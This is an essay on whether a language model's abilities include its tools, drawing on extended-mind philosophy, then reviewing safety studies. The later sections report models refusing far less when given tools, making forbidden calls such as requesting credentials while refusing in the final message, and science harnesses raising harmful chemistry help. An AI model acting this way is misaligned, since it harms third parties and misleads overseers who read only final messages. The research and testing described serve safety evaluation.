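The scores in Zhou and Li's experiment don't determine whether the ability to prove the theorems belongs to the model, the engine or both together. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people who use notebooks and calculators since the 1990s, and some have recently applied their answers to language models.

A single example can show how the answers differ. A user asks a model for the number *x* that satisfies *x*³ + *x* = 1000. The model writes this program and sends it to a Python interpreter:

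```
low, high = 0, 10
for step in range(50):
    middle = (low + high) / 2
    if middle**3 + middle < 1000:
        low = middle
    else:
        high = middle
print(round(low, 5))
```

At *x* = 0 the left side of the equation is 0, and at *x* = 10 it is 1010, so the answer lies in between. Each pass of the loop tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer. The interpreter does the arithmetic for 50 passes of this method, which the model supplied, and the program prints 9.96667. The model then reports that number.

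### Succeeding when it tries

People often explain an ability by what would happen if someone tried. A person can swim a length, for example, if they would usually reach the far end on trying. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. They don't assume that a model literally tries to do anything, so they ask instead whether its output is best explained as directed at the task. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained that way. Background conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each token, and any software around the model.

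To test for this, they suggest changing the input in two ways. A change that matters for the task should change the output, and a change that doesn't matter should leave it the same. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. It is only repeating a number, so the answer is no evidence that it can add.

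Changing 1000 to 1001 in the cubic equation should change the model's answer to 9.97001, and rewording "solve" as "find the root of" should leave it at 9.96667. A model that had only memorised this exercise would fail the first check.

A model needs to succeed under only one set of conditions to count as having an ability, so failure with a poor prompt doesn't show that it lacks the ability. For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, instead of under identical conditions. If those conditions can include an interpreter, the model can solve the cubic, and it keeps that ability even when no interpreter is connected.

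This seems too generous. A model given a ready-made equation solver instead could copy the equation into a call, receive 9.96667 and copy that into its answer. It would pass both checks, since a different equation gives a different root and a rewording doesn't, but it would have done little more than relay text. Harding and Sharadin do rule out conditions in which a model succeeds by repeating an answer from its prompt, because repeating then explains the output better than doing the task. They could treat the solver in the same way. A tester might look for copying by making the solver return a wrong root, but this would also catch some models that had written a good program, since Yang and colleagues found that models often adopt altered numbers from a code executor.

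A better reply uses Harding and Sharadin's distinction between what people can do with a model and what the model can do alone. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it alone. Similarly, a model might be able to solve cubics with an interpreter, or with a solver, but not unaided. Claims about what the model can do with each tool and what it can do unaided need different evidence, and a tester can check each claim separately.

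### Where the model ends

For Harding and Sharadin, the model is only the function defined by its weights and architecture, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every possible next token. On their view, the interpreter, the harness and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are background conditions, even though training used a particular tokenizer. They point out that testers do vary such things, and that changing the tokenizer has improved models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

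They call this boundary "largely conventional" and offer a principle for choosing it, the *fixed-point* perspective. It makes sense to treat a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that testers hold that feature fixed across all evaluations of the model.

Suppose every test of a model includes a Python interpreter. On this principle, the interpreter is part of the model, so the model solves the cubic without outside help. If one tester then runs the same weights with the interpreter off, the interpreter is no longer fixed and stops being part of the model. The model now needs a tool for something it previously did alone, even though neither the weights nor the interpreter has changed.

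The boundary can also differ between two groups of testers at the same time. Customers who use a commercial model through a website can't remove its hidden instructions or content filter, so both are fixed for them, but the developer can remove both.

There is still a good reason for the principle. If a feature never varies, the results can't separate its contribution from that of the weights, as with Lewontin's example of a gene that everyone shares. Counting the feature as part of the model avoids an untested claim about the weights alone. It also fits ordinary usage, since people don't specify "with tokenizer" when they report a score.

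The fixed-point principle is a sensible convention for labelling results, which is roughly how Harding and Sharadin present it, but it doesn't locate the ability. Whether the weights would find the root unaided is a fact about them even before anyone checks. Under the principle, though, a developer could enlarge what counts as its model simply by never running a test without tools. The principle also doesn't help predict what happens when the interpreter breaks down.

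### Ability and opportunity

A good baseball player has the generic ability to hit home runs, but perhaps not the specific ability to hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to a model with an imaginary content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce such outputs, but the model keeps its generic ability to produce them, which the filter only *masks*.

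When the tester in the opening section switched off the model's Python interpreter, the model kept its general ability to solve cubics using Python but lost the opportunity to exercise it, like a pianist in a house without a piano.

We can test whether a model failed for lack of ability or lack of opportunity by supplying the opportunity without changing the weights. Schick and colleagues' smallest models had a calculator and hardly benefited from it, so they lacked the ability. Without such a test, someone could use this distinction to excuse any failure as a lack of opportunity.

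A model can also have the opportunity to do something and never try. Harding and Sharadin discuss an imaginary model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. If it tried, it would presumably succeed, so their analysis seems to credit it with an ability that the training removed. They suggest fixing this with a requirement from earlier work on human abilities, that some action leading to success be practically available to the agent. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that it writes text that performs the action.

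For tools, this is close to the chance of a call, *c* in the opening formula. On Gong and colleagues' analysis prompts, a call was practically unavailable to Qwen3-8B, even though its weights contained what it needed to start one. Changing one verb in the request led to a call, so Qwen3-8B had the general ability throughout.

### Otto's notebook and the interpreter

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some things outside a person's head are part of the person's mind, not just equipment it uses. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with a button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to move it into place.

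Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except location. This leads to their *parity principle*, which holds that an outside process is part of a person's thinking if people would readily count it as thinking were it to happen in the head.

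Their best-known example extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They stress that Otto consults the notebook constantly, can easily access its contents, and automatically accepts what he finds.

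The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about processes from the claim about beliefs, and the cubic equation example mainly concerns processes. The model could do the 50 halvings in its own written working, and most people would then say it had solved the equation. By parity, the same halvings are also part of the solving when the interpreter does them. Zubić and colleagues proved that a recurrent model could absorb a suitable finite tool and behave exactly as before, so parity can even hold literally.

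Language models also make it harder to draw the boundary at the edge of the head. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* notes that a basic language model retains nothing from one pass to the next. When it reasons in writing, it puts each step into the context and reads it back, much as it reads a tool return. Anyone who excludes the interpreter because its results arrive as text in the context would have to exclude most of the model's own reasoning too. A critic can reply that the weights produced the model's written steps but not the interpreter's results, which is a real difference, though it concerns what produced the text rather than where the text is.

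Requiring automatic acceptance has a strange consequence when applied to tools. A model that accepts every result from the interpreter, as Otto accepts what is written in his notebook, would have a better claim to an extended mind than a model that checks every result and so treats the interpreter as an outside source.

Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that a person's real mental resources are the ones they always carry with them, unlike a pocket calculator. They have some sympathy for this objection, but reply that it only requires the connection to be reliable, so a calculator that someone always carried could qualify. For a language model, the answer would then depend on the product, and an interpreter available in every conversation would be a better candidate than one that a few customers switch on. This resembles the fixed-point principle, except that the tool must be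 constant in use, whether or not it is constant in tests.

### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2010) accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to conclude that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve interacts closely with the muscle it controls, but it isn't part of the muscle. Similarly, an interpreter isn't part of a model just because the two exchange text.

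They think that deciding what belongs to a mind requires a "mark of the cognitive", something that distinguishes thinking from other processes. They propose that a cognitive process must meet two conditions. It must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, and it must work in the particular ways that brains do. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed on it, but they argue that a thought about a tree gets its meaning from some natural relation to trees. In the program above, `<` means "less than" by convention, so the interpreter appears to fail the first condition.

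It is unclear whether the language model passes this test. Its words also have conventional meanings, and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside it has meaning of its own. If the model fails as well as the tool, the test can't be used to determine which of them has the competence.

One piece of their evidence is also out of date. To show that brains process information in a special way, they pointed out that devices such as personal computers and mobile phones couldn't process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Computers can now do both. They may do so very differently from brains, but their performance is no longer evidence of that.

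Clark answers the separate warning about coupling in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* by saying he never thought the pencil was thinking. A single neuron in the visual system doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does. The right kind of coupling makes something part of a larger system without giving it all of that system's properties. So one can hold that a model and a Python interpreter together solve equations without believing that the interpreter understands them.

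This is a fair answer to the joke, but it leaves open which system to talk about. The nerve and muscle also form a larger system that moves an arm, and biologists study the nerve, muscle and arm without deciding which is the real unit.

### Embedded but not extended

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, reads the same examples more cautiously. On this *embedded* view, which Wilson (2013) also describes, a person's surroundings can deeply influence thinking, but the thinking takes place in the head.

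Part of Rupert's case is the problem of *cognitive bloat*. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then perhaps everything he could look up on the internet is too. Clark and Chalmers could exclude most of it by requiring that Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, a condition they mention but regard as doubtful. Rupert argues that if they drop this condition, they are left with the bloat, but if they keep it, an event inside Otto's head determines what counts as part of his mind, which favours the embedded view.

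On the embedded view, the model solves the cubic by using an interpreter, and its competence is skill at using one. This view fits how researchers study models. The same weights can work with Python, a pocket calculator or no tool, so to predict how the model will do in a new harness, they need to know which skills carry over.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that brains develop around the tools that people can rely on, so a brain and its usual tools form a matched pair. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude works better with the exact tool definitions from its training. But an embedded theorist can accept this, because a tool can be closely matched to a brain or a model without being part of it.

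Some philosophers have looked for a way to settle the boundary by experiment. According to *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, Kaplan (2012) proposed drawing it with a theory of what makes something a component of a mechanism. The usual test is the philosopher Carl Craver's *mutual manipulability*: something is a component of an activity if changing it changes the activity, and vice versa.

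The interpreter passes the test in the cubic equation example. If a tester secretly doubles the number the interpreter prints, the model's answer will often change. If the user replaces 1000 with 900, the interpreter makes different comparisons. The weather in San Francisco would fail, because a change in the weather changes the model's answer to a question about it, but asking the question doesn't change the weather.

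The test's result depends on which activity the tester chooses. The interpreter is a component of finding the root but not of writing the program, because it hasn't run yet when the model writes the program. In a longer chain of calls, though, the output of an earlier call can shape a later program. The test gives a factual answer once someone has named the activity, but much of the original dispute is about which activity counts as the model's own.

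It may also be too broad. Cutting the electricity prevents an answer, and a longer calculation uses more electricity, but few people would count the power supply as part of the competence.

### A crew and its charts

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins studied how a whole team thinks instead of asking where one person's mind ends. His main example was the navigation of a navy ship. Some crew members sight landmarks and report their bearings, another records the bearings, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. No one works out the position alone, and part of the work happens in the instruments and on the chart. Hutchins treated the crew and equipment as one cognitive system and traced how information moved through it, an approach known as *distributed cognition*.

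Critics of the extended mind can accept such a description. Rupert (2014), in *Distributed Cognition and Extended Mind Theory*, treats it as a fact that intelligent behaviour emerges from interacting elements, some of them distant from where the behaviour occurs. A critic can agree that the crew needs the chart without holding that the chart is part of anyone's mind.

Hutchins also argued that tools usually replace a task with a different one instead of strengthening the skill the original task needed. For example, drawing lines on a chart replaces trigonometry. Similarly, the Python interpreter lets the model describe a long calculation instead of carrying it out, but doesn't make the model better at arithmetic. Comparing the model's scores with and without Python therefore partly compares two different tasks.

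Trott applies distributed cognition to language models and suggests asking what belongs to a particular cognitive system instead of what belongs to a mind. For a web search, the system would include the model, its calls and at least the pages it opened. This limits cognitive bloat, because the rest of the internet played no part in the search.

Tracing information through a whole team can help determine who is competent, although describing the team as a whole may seem to avoid that question. After a ship runs aground, such tracing can help someone decide whom to retrain. If the model reports a wrong root, the record shows whether the program contained the error, the interpreter failed, or the model misread a correct number.

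### A model with a library of philosophy

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) apply the extended-mind debate to a working system. They built Digital Andy, which combines the language model GPT-3.5 with a database of 58 publications by co-author Andy Clark, about 980,000 words divided into short passages. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers in the role of Clark.

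Digital Andy resembles Otto in relying on an external store of information. But Smart and colleagues found that some of that information was redundant. Without the database, the model didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware", and it answered a question about Otto by discussing the origins of the name. When they told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it answered both questions correctly. The information was already in the weights, and the model needed only an instruction to use it. Other answers did depend on the database. The model could describe Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app supplied the right paragraph.

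They conclude that redundancy does no harm as long as the model uses what the app retrieves. Someone who could work out 777 × 999 mentally may still do it on paper, and the paper is as much a part of the calculation as it would be if they couldn't. The same would be true of Python if a model used it to find the root of the cubic but could also find the root in its own written working.

Smart and colleagues see a more serious problem in the fact that the model in Digital Andy never starts the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas in Digital Andy the app searches the database and then runs the model. One could equally call the model part of the app's extended system. They therefore judge that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system. In a footnote, they add that the three of them disagree about how much this matters and that the verdict is the lead author's.

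A model that makes its own calls avoids the problem. Smart and colleagues mention Toolformer and a version of ChatGPT that can use Wolfram's mathematical software. They repeat a report that GPT-3 gave 50000 as the solution to *x* + 40000 = 100000, and argue that if people use tools for such problems, language models should be able to as well. By their standard, the model that wrote the Python program is a better candidate for an extended system than Digital Andy. They don't say that the model is an extended system, and they leave open whether the theory should cover machines.

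Their condition oddly depends on what triggers a search, even when the outcome is the same. Suppose one harness searches automatically before every answer, while another waits for the model to request the search. The same weights could receive the same pages and write the same answer in both, but only the second arrangement would meet the condition. The distinction still has some basis, because only the second arrangement depends on the model's skill at deciding when to call.

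### What remains when the tool is gone

In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Otto can't find the museum without his notebook. They take this kind of drop in competence as a sign that the outside object was part of the system, since removing part of a brain has the same effect. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, places the tool outside the system and defines a user's competence as the performance that remains without it. A tool is *complementary* if it leaves the user competent after it is removed, as a map does, and *competitive* if it makes the user more dependent, as satellite navigation does.

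Krakauer describes this with a mathematical model. In simplified notation, let *K* be the user's competence, from 0 to 1, and let *R* be the share of steps that the user hands over to the tool. Let *T* be the tool's transparency, meaning the fraction of its workings that the user could reconstruct. Competence then changes at the rate

*g*(1 − *R*)(*T* − *K*) − *fRK*

where *g* sets the speed of learning and *f* the speed of forgetting. The first part is the gain from steps that the user performs, which shrinks to nothing as competence approaches the tool's transparency. The second is the loss from steps that the tool performs. If *g* and *f* are equal and the tool is fully transparent, a user who hands over half the steps ends up with a competence of 0.5, and one who hands over nine-tenths ends up with 0.1. With a transparency of only 0.4, handing over half the steps leaves 0.2.

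Reliance on the tool also changes, rising when the tool is available and competence has fallen below a threshold, so a loss of competence can lead to further loss. Two people with the same tool can therefore settle into different stable states, one competent and one dependent, based on what they learned before they had it. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for these two states is only correlational.

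The paper is about people who use tools, including language models. In its mathematics, agent and tool are the same kind of object, so a language model could in principle take the user's place. But a model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so calling Python repeatedly doesn't make it worse at algebra. Only training can change its competence, and training with a tool need not lower it. For example, after training with a search tool, Zhai and colleagues' model could answer more bridge questions without searching than it could before.

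Under Krakauer's definition, the model's competence at the cubic equation is its performance without the interpreter. This is easy to measure, but it excludes the model's knowledge of how to write the program. The same definition implies that a violinist has no competence at the violin without an instrument. Krakauer can reply that the paper uses a separate term, "capability", for performance with the tool.

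A tester can measure much of the skill without the tool. The model can write a program with no interpreter connected, and the tester can run it elsewhere to see whether it works. To test how the model reads results, the tester can put a recorded tool output into the context. What the model can still do without the tool therefore depends on whether the tester asks for the root or for a program that computes it.

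### Which disagreements are about facts?

Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions under which a model does best, while Krakauer looks at how it does without the tool. They could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the model is competent at solving the cubic. That disagreement is about words, as is a proposal by the linguist Tal Linzen, which Trott quotes, that a language model combined with a Python interpreter should no longer count as a language model.

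Other questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's definitions:

| Question about the cubic equation | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Would the same weights find the root without the interpreter? | Running the model with the interpreter off |
| Does the model rely on the number that the interpreter prints? | Altering the number |
| Does the model or the harness decide to run a program? | Reading the harness's code and the record of calls |
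| Does training with Python weaken the model's unaided algebra? | Testing without Python before and after training |
| Is the interpreter part of the model? | Choosing a boundary |
| Does "can solve" allow the use of tools? | Choosing a meaning |

Clark and Chalmers would object to treating the boundary as just a choice. They argue that counting outside processes as thinking changes how scientists work, because methods for studying processes in the head then apply outside it too. Adams and Aizawa expect little to come of this, because tools work in so many different ways that a single science of brains and tools would discover almost nothing general. This part of the disagreement is factual, though no single experiment could settle it.

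Research on language models gives each side some support. The same four skills recur with very different tools, and one formula can describe a single call to any of them. But the formula represents the tool only by its chance of returning a correct result, and explaining that chance requires arithmetic for a calculator, the quality of the index for a search engine, and meteorology for a weather service.

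## What the answer changes for safety testing and alignment training

*Alignment training* changes a model's weights to make it behave as its developer intends, for example by refusing to help with a crime. If a company later connects the model to a search engine or a command shell, the weights stay the same but the system can do more, possibly in areas that the alignment training never covered.

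If a developer keeps some dangerous information out of a model's training data, the model can't reveal it from memory, but it may be able to find it once someone connects a search engine. A safeguard that depends on the weights lacking something stops working when a tool supplies it.

One reply is that a tool does nothing until the model calls it. The same weights that produce refusals also determine whether the model searches, what it searches for and how it uses the results. Much of the competence is skill at calling the tool, which alignment training can change, though it could do little about a competence that lay entirely in the tool. On this view, a model that has learned not to help with a crime won't run searches to help with one either.

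This reply assumes that refusals learned in conversation carry over to tool calls and that the model can tell what its calls will lead to. The second assumption may be false when the tool is itself a language model and does most of the work where the calling model can't see it.

### The same requests with and without tools

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over by giving eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with functions that could carry them out. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

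| Model | No tools | Tools listed, model told to reply in prose | Model told to call the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

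Refusals fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. Just listing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the fall, even though the prompt asked for a reply in prose. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without offering any tools had little consistent effect.

Testing only in conversation would have missed large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often without tools, but their refusal rates differed by 68 points when they were told to call tools.

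The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the scoring changed between settings. A language model judged the replies when there were no tools, but in the other settings the researchers checked for calls to the functions paired with the task. Their description suggests that every reply without such a call counted as a refusal. If so, a model could give harmful advice in prose and still be scored as refusing. A harmless preliminary call to one of those functions would count as compliance.

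The effect was smaller in models that answer questions about images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models tools for zooming, tagging objects, reading text and running code. The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across three sets of requests. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. Much of the difference between the two studies may be because these tools mostly help a model examine a picture, whereas AgentHarm's functions would carry out the harmful task.

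In a further test, Takehi and colleagues gave the models only a zoom tool, then replaced it with a fake one that returned the original image. The models failed to refuse about 34% of requests in both cases, so the extra detail that zooming provides wasn't what weakened their refusals.

The researchers suggest that a harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate, and they found more failures in runs with more calls. This is weak evidence, because a model that refuses at once has no reason to make more calls, so refusing could be what keeps the number low. A better test repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, which reduced failures by an average of 7.6%. But a reminder might also help a model without tools.

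Access to information can have a similar effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that refusal rates fell on four benchmarks when models could search Wikipedia or the web. Adding safety instructions to the prompt usually reversed only part of the drop.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The models in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment still registered that requests were harmful when they had tools. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation, then applied it to prompts with tools. When they compared one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher on this direction 76% to 91% of the time. But at the same level of this signal, the models refused less often when they had tools, especially for milder requests. This resembles the earlier finding that models contain information about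 whether they need a tool but often don't use it.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, in conversation and with tools. It counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by leaving out a required authorisation. When the models had tools, they made unsafe calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in conversation. Some of this gap between conversation and tool use may come from wording, since the prompts with tools also named the tools to use.

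In four of the five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in conversation prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma 3 27B but only 13% to 34% in the others. Where this worked, it was mostly because the model stopped calling any tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

In the opening formula, the refusal signal mainly affects *c*, the chance of a call, and does little to improve the call itself. This matters for alignment training because many tasks have both a safe call and an unsafe one. A hospital assistant that never opened a patient's record would be useless, so it has to learn to open records only with the right authorisation, which practice at refusing in conversation doesn't teach.

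Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't determine whether the gap comes from early text prediction, alignment training, training in tool use, or some combination. Their experiments therefore don't establish that developers did alignment training in conversation and left out tool use. An experiment that varied one stage of training at a time could distinguish between these explanations.

### Refusing in words and calling anyway

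A model can also refuse and make the forbidden call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools for jobs such as managing clinical data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they made a forbidden call and refused in the final message in 219 runs, or about 5%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had already made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused.

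Not all of these cases are contradictions. The researchers scored the last message, which came after all the calls, and the simulated tools returned protected data regardless of the query. A model might have opened a file, found it was sensitive, and then declined to share it. That is better than revealing the contents, but a late refusal doesn't undo a call that has already sent money or deleted something.

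A tester who reads only the final message would record all 219 runs as refusals. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this error by scoring unsafe advice, attempted calls and completed changes separately. The separate scores also show whether the model refrained from a call or the harness blocked it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared much safer than the other models, mostly because it called tools less often. With a neutral prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it called no tool at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A harness or further training that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 call tools more often might therefore remove much of its advantage.

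### Work that the calling model does not see

There is less direct evidence about tools that do important work the model can't see. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, models often accepted a sub-agent's false summary of a document they hadn't seen. The same arrangement could hide a harmful action from the model.

Suppose a model asks a second model to free disk space, and the second model deletes a customer's records. The first model sent a harmless request and received a message that the job was done. Its alignment training could not have prevented the deletion, which depended on the second model's training and the limits set by the harness. A developer could also replace the second model with a less cautious one without changing the first model's weights.

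The calling model may also rely on its tools to block unsafe calls. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning, but decided to let the tools' access controls determine what was allowed. It then requested passwords and other credentials. The harness blocked those calls, but nothing would have stopped them in the runs without enforcement.

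A harness can block forbidden calls without the model's cooperation. When it did, the models attempted those calls about as often as before, but with a neutral prompt, the share of runs in which they revealed protected data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Checking each call separately can still miss a harmful sequence made up of individually harmless calls.

How well a safeguard inside the tool works may depend more on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could decline to return results and explain why. On unanswerable questions, this reduced made-up answers by 84% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. It helped little with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. A tool can't stop a model from using what is already in its weights.

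### One model in five harnesses

Results with one set of tools may not hold for another. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five harnesses built for scientific research and gave them 50 harmful chemistry requests. They ran each request three times and counted a request if any of its replies gave meaningful help. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 on the requests as originally worded.

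| Harness | Requests that received harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| STELLA | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% |
| Biomni | 24% |
| DrugAgent | 72% |

The weights were the same in every row. A tester who tried GPT-5.2 only in STELLA would conclude that a science harness made no difference, while one who tried it only in DrugAgent would conclude that the harness removed most of the model's caution. GPT-6-Luna's rate, by contrast, changed by at most 2 points in any of the five harnesses, so the problem is not inevitable, though the experiment doesn't show why that model was more stable.

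Lee and colleagues count a reply to a harmful request only if it would actually help, so their measure combines willingness with ability. A harness could raise the rate by reducing refusals or improving answers. Better answers probably explain little of the rise for GPT-5.2. Its score on 50 difficult science questions rose from 62% to 68% in ChemToolAgent and 70% in Biomni, a gain of three or four questions, while the number of harmful requests it helped with rose from one to ten and twelve, respectively.

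The researchers don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. Each harness combines its own instructions, tools and sequence of model calls, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or surrounding software change, and keeping the model without a harness as a baseline. Without that baseline, a tester can't tell whether the model already had a problem before the harness was added.

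Tests of ability and tests of refusal need different setups. To estimate what a determined person could achieve with a system, a tester should use strong tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a refusal would hide the ability. To learn whether the system refuses, the tester should use the model version, instructions and tools that users will have.

Testing a model without tools can make it look much weaker than it is. In the opening section's example, the model scored 5% without the tool and 65% with it. A score without tools also can't show whether a model would improve as soon as someone connected a tool or only after further training.

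### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests for abilities that could cause severe harm. It calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, at its highest-capability settings and with the best available harnesses. Because harnesses keep improving, it treats each round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its highest level of concern for cybersecurity also explicitly mentions a model with tools.

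The framework covers new agent systems that substantially extend what AI can do. It also requires a new assessment when changed conditions, such as "significant new features", mean an earlier report no longer applies. A powerful new tool could qualify, and an internal advisory group decides unclear cases. It is less clear what would prompt a new assessment if an outside company connected the model to a tool that OpenAI had never tested.

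A new tool would affect several of the framework's possible arguments for safety in different ways. A developer might argue that a model lacks the ability to act alone, or that it lacks the access needed to cause harm. A new tool can undermine either argument even if the weights stay the same. A developer might instead argue that the model applies human values consistently in unfamiliar settings. That argument could still hold after the tool is added, but only if the model's behaviour carries over, and the refusal experiments show that this can't be assumed.

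OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies that framework to legal requirements, says risk assessment may take place during development and after deployment. Assessing risk after deployment makes sense if the tools can change after release.

Other developers have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists testing that doesn't underestimate a model's full abilities among the elements that developers' policies share.

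According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use testing methods that match both how they expect a model to be used and the abilities of people who might misuse it. The code's examples of what to adapt include harnesses and tools. Meeting both conditions may take more than one set of tools, because someone planning harm might build a more specialised harness than an ordinary customer would.

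The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, as its drafters explain in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Testing with tools can be risky, since a capable model might do real damage during the test. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever reinforcement learning or evaluation of its more capable models involves tools. It extended the requirement to every use of its Astra model with tools after deciding on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.
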